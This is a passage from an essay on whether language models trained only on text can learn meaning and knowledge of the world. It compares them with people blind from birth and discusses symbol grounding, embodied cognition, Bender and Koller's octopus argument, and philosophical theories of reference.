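The same reasoning applies to many obvious facts. Nobody needs to write that unsupported things fall, but reports of dropped cups, ladders and parachutes make sense only if things do fall. An obvious fact affects far more sentences than an obscure one, so it may be easier to recover even if nobody states it. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott gives the example "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Trott had expected that only a learner with physical experience could tell that "it" refers to the vase, but some models trained only on text respond to such sentences much as people do. They are still less sensitive than people to physical plausibility.

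The reply does not extend to facts that make no difference to anything people write, since no amount of text will reveal them. The color of a stranger's front door may be such a fact, but a person who has only read about the stranger couldn't know it either. When obscure facts do leave traces in text, models recover them to varying degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's largest model reached an R² of only 0.36 for places within New York City, which they attribute to the obscurity of most of those places, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

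### Whom to believe

People are selective about whom they believe. In an experiment by Harris, Koenig and Fabrice Clément, three- and four-year-olds watched one speaker name familiar objects, such as a shoe and a cup, correctly and another name them incorrectly. The speakers then gave different names, "modi" and "toma", to an object the children had never seen. The Harvard Gazette reports that most of the children used the name given by the speaker who had been right before. A base model, by contrast, trains on errors and lies as well as facts, and its loss does not measure whether the text is true.

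But text also contains clues about which sources are reliable. Accurate sources tend to agree with one another, although popular misconceptions also appear in many places. Wording can be a clue too. In Live Science's *How Children Learn About God and Science*, Harris suggests that children are surer of germs than of God because adults talk about germs in a matter-of-fact way. People rarely say "I believe in germs." A model can learn the same difference in tone, which helps it tell an encyclopedia from a conspiracy forum and so predict both better.

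In 2023, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a rough counterpart of the "modi" experiment on language models. They trained the models on definitions marked with one of two tags. Only the definitions with the first tag agreed with other information in the training data. The models then relied more on new definitions that had the first tag. So training to predict can teach a model to treat some sources as more reliable.

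Children still differ from base models in how they use a source's reliability. Children use it to decide what to believe, while a base model uses it to predict what each kind of source will say, including the unreliable ones. Post-training can reduce this difference by rewarding accurate answers. People can also sometimes check a claim for themselves, whereas a model in base training can only compare it with other text. SRCD's *Studies Show Children Don't Believe Everything They Are Told* (2022) reports that older children are more likely than younger ones to test an adult's surprising claim effectively.

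How much this matters depends on why people are entitled to trust testimony. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes global reductionism, the view that trust in testimony rests on perception, memory and inference. Someone hears that a friend got a puppy, remembers that people have usually turned out to be right, and infers that the friend probably has one. A common objection is that nobody has personally checked enough claims, of enough kinds, to know that people are usually right. If this objection is correct, people mostly judge testimony by other testimony, as models do. But people can also check some claims by perception, for example by seeing the puppy. A text-only model cannot do this however much text it has, so its source of evidence differs in kind from a person's. This difference matters little in practice for claims about electrons,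 which very few people have checked themselves.

### Acquaintance and description

Some philosophers would object that testimony depends on earlier experience. In the early 20th century, Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from direct awareness of something, from knowledge by description. In his example, Otto von Bismarck was directly aware of himself, but everyone else knows him through descriptions such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Russell held that people can understand a description only if it is ultimately made up of things they are acquainted with. On this view, children understand "germs are living things too small to see" because they have seen living things and small things. A text-only model has only descriptions, each of which leads to further descriptions.

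This is the most serious objection, because it concerns where the chain of descriptions begins, and more text only makes the chain longer. But a learner may need very little direct acquaintance with things. Much of what "germ" means to a child comes from how germs relate to other things. They are smaller than an eyelash, they spread by touch, and washing removes them. A learner can recover such relations from text. What text leaves open may then be like the choice between the map of the four towns and its mirror image. A sentence such as "someone walking from A to C passes B on the left" would settle that choice for any reader who can tell left from right.

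In 2021, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much a model needs from outside its training text to connect words to what they describe. They gave GPT-3 and smaller models a few examples in which a grid of symbols showed what a word such as "left" means, then tested related words, such as "right", for which they had given no example. The smaller models had difficulty, but the largest often got the new words right. It had apparently learned from text how the direction words are related, so a few examples were enough to connect the others to the grid. The grid was itself made of text, so the result shows how few examples a model needs, but not that it had any contact with real space.

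Trott argues more generally that a model could in principle learn from words to pass any test whose questions and answers are in words, even if people use their experience to pass it. Anything that acquaintance adds beyond this would be something people can't put into words, so a written test would not detect its absence. That makes Russell's objection hard to test on models, but it also limits what the objection can show. Anyone who claims that a text-only model will reason badly about colors has to name questions about color that it gets wrong. People blind from birth also learn about color mainly from what others say, so their answers to such questions give some idea of what the experience itself contributes.

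## What sensory and bodily experience adds

Nobody can touch or hear color, so people blind from birth must learn almost everything they know about it from what other people say and write. For color, this puts them close to the position of a text-only model, so their knowledge is good evidence of how far a human learner can get with words alone.

### Color and seeing without sight

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, asked 48 college students to rank 36 pairs of color names from most to least similar. Sixteen had been totally blind since infancy, 16 had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 could see. A program turned each group's rankings into a map with similar colors close together. On the sighted students' map, the colors lay on a circle in the order of the spectrum, from red through yellow, green and blue to violet, with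 violet next to red. The students who had been blind since infancy produced nearly the same circle, except that they swapped two neighboring pairs, gold with yellow and purple with violet.

Individual blind students varied much more, though. The group's map explained more than half of the variation in rankings for every sighted student, but for only seven of the 16 early-blind students. An earlier study by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had found no circle among six blind adults, only a division into warm and cool colors. So people can learn from words how colors relate to one another, but not everyone does.

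The early-blind students said they had learned about colors mainly from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Marmor points out that grammar also contains clues, since English speakers call some greens "bluish" but never call a yellow "bluish". Word embeddings arrange the months in a circle because of similar clues, and Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colors roughly as people do.

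Blind children also learn what sort of thing a color is. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colors belong to physical objects and that only eyes can perceive them. She did not make the kind of mistake John Locke thought a blind person might make, such as taking "yellow" for a texture after hearing that marigolds are yellow. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) describes a blind eight-year-old who asked what color her chair was. When told it was blue, she asked for a red or pink one, because blue is "a boy colour".

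However, Bedny and Saxe report that blind adults who could name the colors of fruits and vegetables still ignored color when they judged how similar a banana is to a lemon.

Blind children start to say "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children do. Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, tested what a blind three-year-old meant by these words. She tapped or banged a table when told to touch it, but ran her hands all over it when told to look at it. For her, looking meant exploring with her main sense, yet she knew that her mother looked in a different way. To let her mother see an object, she usually held it up at a distance instead of handing it over. To stop her mother from seeing it, she put her body in between.

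Landau and Gleitman then searched 15 hours of video for what could have taught her this. Her mother tended to say "look" when an object was within the girl's reach, but she also said "play" and "put" at such moments. The sentences provided the missing information. Her mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Together, the situations and the sentence patterns were enough to tell every common verb apart. So the girl could use the kind of evidence a language model learns from, but she also had an object in her hand and her mother beside her.

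Adults blind from birth can understand verbs for seeing and for giving off light very precisely. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared how 25 blind and 22 sighted people understood these verbs. Both groups judged a flash to be intense and repeated, a glow faint and steady, a stare long, and a peek brief. The two groups' judgments of how similar the light verbs are to one another had a correlation of 0.90.

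### What animals look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by color. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color. Sighted people made color piles such as white, pink, and black-and-white animals, but blind people did not.

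This is surprising because color was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people described their color piles in a word or two, but gave long and varied descriptions of their shape piles. If blind people learned mostly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

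The blind participants' mistakes support this. Half of them said a hippo has fur, as most mammals do. Asked to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, because ostriches and giraffes both have long necks and legs. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind people said sharks have scales, like other fish, while most sighted people said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

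Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that word statistics could provide much of this knowledge without any inference. They measured, for example, how close "shark" is to words such as "skin" and "feathers" in word embeddings from simple programs. These measurements partly reproduced both groups' judgments of shape, texture and color. The embeddings also contained information about which animals belong together. For the light verbs, the embeddings correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's.

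Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, disputed the argument about color on the grounds that people may seldom mention a property they can easily describe. In a collection of 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the color that appeared most often with an animal was wrong for 23 of the 30 animals. People talk about white elephants, but they seldom have a reason to say that an elephant is gray. A blind person who learned from such descriptions would be unsure about animals' colors, which is what Kim and colleagues found. Ostarek and colleagues added that people also have to learn the kinds of animals, probably from words.

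These objections defeat the argument from color, but the mistakes about hippos and giraffes still suggest inference, since people hardly ever say that hippos have fur. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings, which also implied that goldfish have feathers. They accept that language is a key source of the knowledge, and the remaining disagreement is about how people learn it from language.

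The dispute doesn't settle how large language models learn about appearance. They learn from word statistics, like the simple programs, but they can also combine facts, as Claude did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Learning from word statistics therefore doesn't rule out inference in these models, and probably doesn't in people either.

Blind people may nevertheless rely more on word statistics than sighted people do. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italians decided as quickly as possible whether they had heard a real word. Both groups responded faster to words with very close neighbors in an embedding, and this effect was stronger in the blind group. But that difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and recognizing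 a word is much simpler than working out what an animal looks like.

### Guessing how many colors things have

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a language model to guess how many colors each of 60 man-made things was likely to have. For half of the things, many colors serve a purpose. A fairy tale book has to appeal to children, and the colors of fruit candies show their flavors. For the other half, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers, many colors would be useless or distracting. The researchers paired things of similar shape, such as the fairy tale book and the instruction manual, so that shape could not explain a difference in guesses between the two halves. They used the average guesses of 40 of the sighted adults as a reference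 for comparing the others.

The other 19 sighted people had a mean correlation of 0.72 with the reference group, and the blind people's was 0.59. So the blind people shared much but not all of the sighted people's knowledge. A text-only version of GPT-4 had a mean correlation of 0.5 with both the blind and the sighted people. This comparison may put GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, because averaging the guesses of 40 people removes individual quirks that remain in one model's guesses.

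Hauptman and colleagues infer that blind people reason about causes by considering what an object's maker wanted. A separate group had rated how much having many colors would help each object do its job. These ratings predicted blind people's guesses about color (a correlation of 0.82) about as well as sighted people's (0.84). One blind participant explained that colors in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant mentioned the books at home.

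Such explanations are weak evidence, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons that were wrong. What blind people know about color is more convincing. In earlier research by the same group, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, but they agreed with sighted people that two stop signs are more likely to have the same color than two cars are. They did better on facts they could work out from a thing's purpose than on facts they would have to memorize.

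GPT-4 does not show this pattern. Like people, it gave more colors to the things that need them, by about as large a margin. But it also knows colors that can't be inferred from a purpose, such as the brown of aardvarks and the pink of axolotls (a kind of salamander). It has read and can store so much text that it could have based its guesses on remembered descriptions of similar things. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it thought about the makers' purposes, so Hauptman and colleagues leave open how it made its guesses.

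There are signs that GPT-4's method was partly different from people's. The researchers also measured how many more colors each thing got than its partner in the pair. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with the blind people (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted people (0.23), even though the two groups agreed with each other (0.51). GPT-4 also gave scrapbooking tape far more colors than people did. When asked about the instruction manual, it began its explanation with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one and had presumably learned the phrase from people who had.

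Questions about newly invented objects would better test whether a model reasons about purposes, because no text describes the objects' colors. Researchers could also look for a representation of an object's purpose inside a model and change it, as they did with the Othello board.

### What blind people have besides words

Unlike text-only learners, blind people have touch, hearing, smell and movement, and they talk with people who share their surroundings. Locke argued that a blind person could understand a description of a statue's shape but not of its color, because the person would already know shapes by touch. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' participants did so much better on shape. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* found that early-blind people associated words more strongly with touch than sighted people did, which is evidence that touch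 partly takes the place of sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals and large objects, but about as many for objects they can handle.

Even what blind people know about color may draw on other senses. Many people blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, and van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, found such associations in word statistics. A text-only model can learn the association between blue and cold, but a blind person has also felt cold.

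Blind people also have human brains, which may come with some knowledge built in. Bedny and Saxe describe how, in people blind from birth, areas that normally handle vision respond to language instead. When researchers briefly disrupt these areas with a magnetic pulse, blind people make mistakes in producing verbs, but sighted people do not. Yet blind and sighted people show similar brain responses to the names of animals and tools. Bedny and Saxe conclude that the senses have only a modest effect on concepts, even though experience can greatly change the brain.

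Blind people show that words can largely replace sight in a learner with a human brain and several other senses. A model starts from random numbers and has no senses, so this conclusion doesn't transfer directly to it. Researchers have to test models to find out what words can do without a human brain or other senses.

### How models rate words

Psychologists have asked large numbers of people to rate words on features such as how pleasant the meaning is, how much they experience the thing by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared such ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from language models. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that don't depend on the senses or the body, and further from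 them on features that do.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports results for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For features such as emotion and how easy a thing is to imagine, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and bodily actions, it was 0.35 and 0.57. Both models' correlations were above 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 and 0.58 for actions of the foot or leg.

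Individuals disagree, so the average of many people's answers is a demanding standard. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared single runs of each model with single people. GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another on four of the six senses (sight, touch, taste and the sense of one's own body) and on actions of the hand and arm. GPT-4 still fell short on hearing, smell and the actions of other parts of the body.

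A poor match on such ratings could mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but uses the rating scale differently from people. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study in which Wu and colleagues trained models further on some of the human ratings, and the models' ratings improved substantially. A sample of ratings can teach a model how people use the scale, but not how thousands of other things smell or feel. If the improvement extends to words outside the sample, the models must have already learned much of what they needed from text.

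### Adding images, or only the instruction to imagine them

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 also learned from images. Xu and colleagues found that it improved most on the features most closely related to sight. Its ratings of how strongly people experience something visually had a correlation of 0.76 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. For how easily people can imagine something, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.26. This suggests that images helped, but GPT-4 was also a stronger model in other ways, and OpenAI published too little about the differences for anyone to isolate the images' effect.

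In a broader comparison, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* that visual training did little to improve models' knowledge of what people perceive with their senses. They conclude that developers need a more effective way to integrate such knowledge. One possible explanation is that the questions were in words, and text already provides most of what a model needs to answer them. Another is that models learn from images but fail to connect this with what they know from text. If so, developers could fix the problem by changing how they combine the two kinds of training.

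Text-only models may also represent more about appearance than they normally use. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung gave such models captions and told them to imagine seeing what the captions described. They then tested whether the captions a model represented as similar went with pictures that a separate model, trained on images, also represented as similar. The instruction to imagine seeing increased this agreement, and an instruction to imagine hearing increased agreement with a model trained on sound.

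The instruction contains no information about any picture, so the models must already have had the information that produced the closer match. A test without such an instruction can therefore underestimate how much a model has learned about the senses from text, though this doesn't mean that the models see anything.

### Embodied cognition

Whether sensory and bodily experience matters for reasoning depends on what concepts are. Researchers in embodied cognition treat the body and its surroundings as essential parts of thinking. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes one branch of this research, grounded cognition, which studies how concepts get their meaning from perception and action. In the most radical version, understanding the word "kick" means partly reactivating the brain circuits used to kick, and language contributes very little. If that were right, a system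 without senses or limbs could not understand the word at all. The traditional opposing view is that concepts are abstract symbols, independent of the senses.

Some of the best-known evidence for the radical version has not held up. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people judged whether a sentence made sense faster when the hand movement they used to answer matched the action in the sentence. For example, people would respond faster to "Art gave you the pen" when they answered by moving a hand towards the body. Richard Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the average effect was practically zero.

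Brain scans show activity in sensory and motor areas when people understand words, but this activity could be a side effect of understanding. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who lack one of the senses still have a concept. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses people blind from birth for this reason. Blind people acquire concepts very similar to those of sighted people without any visual images, although Aristotle thought that people can't think without mental images.

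This test doesn't rule out a weaker version of the theory. Bedny and Saxe point out that concepts could still consist of sensory images if blind people used images from touch or hearing in place of visual ones. A brain area that represents shape could respond similarly in blind and sighted people, even if it got the shape from the hands in blind people and from the eyes in sighted people. Rainbows are harder for this version to explain, because people can't touch or hear them. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to either "rain", which they can feel and hear, or "freedom", which nobody can perceive. So blind people don't simply treat a visual word as an abstract one, even if they have no sensation to attach to it.

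Abstract words are a problem for the theory in sighted people too. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that research on embodiment concentrates on sentences about things like kicking a ball, while much of language is about things with no obvious look or feel. Defenders of grounding reply that people ground abstract concepts in emotions, bodily feelings and social situations. Trott also says that the case against grounding is a loose collection of observations rather than a developed theory.

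*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested whether models do the same. It took two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for concepts, and repeated them with 21 models. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's in how they grounded abstract concepts. The study also found features inside two Gemma 3 models that correspond to senses, feelings and social situations. The models therefore seem to represent this side of abstract concepts, but their lists don't reflect it as people's do.

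There is good evidence that sensory and bodily experience shapes the details of people's concepts and what comes to mind first, but not that people need any particular sense to have a concept. People who lacked every sense would be a stronger test, but they could not learn language, so evidence from people can't establish whether a learner needs at least some sensation.

### What words leave out

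Text is a good source for anything that affects what people say, including how colors relate to one another, what kind of thing an animal is, what an object is for and how people feel about it. It is a poorer source for details that everyone can see but few people mention. In the study by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people reliably judged bears to be larger than cows. Such gaps should shrink with more text. A blind person is unlikely to have heard what color an aardvark is, but GPT-4's training text included it. For this kind of knowledge, the difference between a text-only model and a person is one of degree, and a large model may have more of it than most sighted people.

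Marmor notes that someone blind from birth who suddenly gained sight could not point to the color that "red" names, however well they knew how red relates to orange. The 12th-century philosopher Ibn Tufayl was more optimistic. In a passage that Bedny and Saxe quote, he imagined a blind man who gains his sight, walks through his town and finds that everything looks as he had believed it would.

In 2011, Richard Held, Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues tested something close to this in India, with five patients aged 8 to 17 who had just gained sight through surgery. The patients felt a toy block and then had to pick it out by eye from two blocks. They did barely better than chance, although they could match blocks well by touch alone or by sight alone. Some improved greatly within days. They had known the shapes for years, so they probably had to learn how this knowledge connects with what they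 saw.

A text-only model can't learn that connection from any amount of text, because none of its input is visual. This is a difference in kind from a sighted person, but it applies only to models limited to text. A model that also takes images can learn to pick out a red block, though current ones still make some simple visual mistakes. Handling things is harder to add than sight. A person who has read every book about cycling will still fall off at first, because balancing takes practice in which each movement changes what the rider feels next. A model would need a body, or a good simulation of one, to practice this way.

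These gaps come from what the training data contains, not from prediction itself. A network can learn to predict the next image or the next sensor reading from a robot's arm just as it can learn to predict the next word. The gaps therefore reflect a model's source of evidence and don't show whether it can reason. Similarly, a person who has never ridden a bicycle can still work out why one stays upright.

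## Whether words learned from text are about anything

A text-only model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, and roughly where Cairo is relative to Athens. But it might get all such relations right without its word "Cairo" referring to the city, just as an adding machine can add correctly without referring to apples. Specialists disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom thought that a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

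### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one unknown string of characters, finds only more unknown strings, and never arrives at a meaning. This is very difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language. He argued that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is like the learner with no first language, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

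Harnad's solution was to connect some words to the senses. A system could learn from experience to pick out horses and stripes, and could then understand "zebra" from the definition "a striped horse" without ever having seen one. Most words can be learned this way. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) found that, in real dictionaries, a learner needs to know at most about a tenth of the words by other means before definitions can supply the rest.

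Ordinary text contains far more information than a dictionary, and programs can use it to do what Harnad called difficult. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) mentions programs that learn two languages from separate texts, without translations, and then match words across them. This works because the words for similar things are related in similar ways in both languages. But it only connects Chinese words to English ones, so it doesn't help with the version Harnad called impossible.

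In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but holds that it lacks a direct connection between words and things. He suggests that regularities in language itself, which emerge only in very large amounts of text, partly make up for this.

### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known version of this argument against language models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

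The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what any of these words stand for and cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation:

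M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, such as "Open the window!", and I is the set of intentions that people use expressions to convey, such as getting somebody to open a particular window. M contains the pairs that belong together, and to understand an expression is to get from it to the intention. Their argument is then:

1. A system trained only on text receives only expressions.
2. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
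3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

They support the premise about one-sided learning by describing a model trained on all the Java code on a public website but never shown what any of it does when it runs. They write that it would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because nothing in its training connected programs with outputs.

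The argument concerns base models trained only on text, so it does not apply to most current chatbots. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code that comes with tests that specify what it should return. Reinforcement learning in which a model runs its own code and receives the results provides much more of what the Java reader lacked.

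A common reply is that the octopus had too little text, since it overheard only two people, while a language model is trained on survival manuals and hunters' memoirs. Bender and Koller answer that the amount doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Their answer assumes a system can only memorize if it hasn't learned meaning. But Claude added 36 and 59 without having memorized the sum, so a model can work out new answers whether or not its words refer to anything.

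Bender and Koller also tried their examples on GPT-2. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and then run to the store. In five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged that no model trained only on text could do this sum. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples in its prompt. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that models now also give plausible answers about coconut catapults.

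Another reason the bear is a poor example is that B cannot see it either. B can help only by sending words through the cable, and that help depends on knowing how sticks, bears and weapons are related. A learner can get much of that knowledge from text.

The octopus would still fail if someone put a coconut, a mango and a stone in front of it and asked for the coconut. More messages would not help, for the same reason that knowing blocks by touch did not at first help Held's patients recognize them by sight. So Bender and Koller were wrong about what a text-only model could say, but right that it cannot match its words to objects in front of it. Whether "coconut" therefore means nothing to the octopus depends on what meaning is.

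### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist, and they understand "justice" without being able to point to it. Abstract words like "justice" are common. Trott cites an estimate that any five words of ordinary language have a 73% chance of including one at least as abstract as "idea".

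According to conceptual role theory, even "postage stamp" gets its meaning mostly from how it relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, or sell stamps that exist only online. People would recognize these as stamps because someone pays for them to have a letter delivered. Similarly, most people who use the equation force = mass × acceleration can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how the three quantities depend on one another.

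A learner can recover such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. This also answers the premise that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, since one side can carry a lot of information about the other if the other produced it.

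They treat reference as one optional part of a word's meaning that, like color, matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but it has other parts. The word "water" likewise had a meaning before anyone knew water's chemical composition, and the discovery added to that meaning.

Some of their examples are weaker than they look. One is "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing because nobody has made one. But "aphid" and "accordion" do refer to things. Russell would say that people understand the phrase only because they can trace its parts back to things they know directly.

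A more serious problem is that relations alone do not determine what a word refers to. The text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth much as other texts encode the layout of Egypt, and the map of the four towns and its mirror image fit the texts equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, so something besides coherence must connect one of them to the actual world.

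The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated the problem with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both said "water" in the same situations and drew the same inferences from it. Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

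### Referring through other people

Putnam's own explanation was that reference depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and on other people, a view philosophers call externalism. He could not tell an elm from a beech. If he had pointed to an elm and called it a beech, he would still have said something false, so his word "beech" must have referred to beeches. It did because some people in his community could tell the trees apart, and he used the word for whatever they used it for.

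Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, extend it to models. Suppose ants in the sand happen to form a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about anyone. Now suppose that Luke, a student, sends the same sentence as a text message because he read it in a very short article. The sentence is all he has ever heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has still said something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano.

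Luke has no experience of Peano and no correct beliefs about him, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the word is what separates him from the ants. Luke got "Peano" from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. A language model trained on the same article got the word from the same chain. The text it receives is therefore more than shapes, even if the model cannot trace where the words came from.

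This works only if the model belongs to the community in the relevant way, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that reference requires intentions, which models lack. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding. A child who says "Grandma" doesn't think about linguistic communities, and at most has an implicit intention to use the word as others do. It is hard to say whether a model has even that intention, because some philosophers think intending anything requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

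They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends the messages he composes with his brain. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano, though he has only ever perceived text. Izzy is a persuasive example partly because he is human and wants to get out. A skeptic can say that this gives him intentions and that a model has nothing like it, but then the skeptic can no longer object that the model has only ever received text.

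Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish between whether a model's words refer and whether the model itself refers to anything, and they argue only about the words. Even if they are right, their conclusion is modest, because the name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to Peano, and the encyclopedia knows nothing about him.

### Referring through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask instead whether the states inside a model are about anything. Using theories that philosophers developed for animals, they propose that for a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information.

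Carrying information about something isn't enough to be about it in the way a thought is. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken. Selection makes mistakes possible by giving things functions they can fail to perform. Evolution favored some neurons in the brain because they respond to edges in what a person sees. If one of them responds when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, so it has misrepresented the scene.

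A text-only model can meet the condition about information, since text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to argue that it can also meet the condition about selection. Training a model to give accurate answers strengthens internal states that track the facts, because those states lead to accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in domains with strict rules. For example, training strengthened the Othello network's representation of the board because that representation helped to predict legal moves.

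How well training ties a model's internal states to the facts depends on the reward. If a program checks whether the model's code runs correctly, training favors states that track what the code does. If human raters judge the answers, it favors states that track what the raters will approve of, so where most raters share a misconception, such a state would be about their opinions rather than the facts.

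Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states that are about things without understanding language or having a mind. A commenter objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing, which is true but doesn't contradict their claim. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the kind of grounding that matters is a connection to things in the world, but considers the problem unsolved.

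### Whether thought needs the senses

Harnad's solution requires senses, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does, and a network that learns from millions of these lifelong recordings to predict the next few seconds. This network would connect "coconut" with the look, weight and taste of coconuts. But like a language model, it would only predict records of other people's contact with the world. If learning from records prevents a language model from referring to anything, adding sights and tastes to the records would not solve the problem.

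The philosopher David Chalmers asked a more general question in his 2023 address "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" He argues that there could in principle be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna similarly imagined a man created floating in empty space without any sensation, even of his own limbs, and held that the man would still know that he existed. A pure thinker could presumably also think about mathematics. Chalmers accepts that the lack of senses would significantly limit what someone could think, and a pure thinker could hardly know what red looks like.

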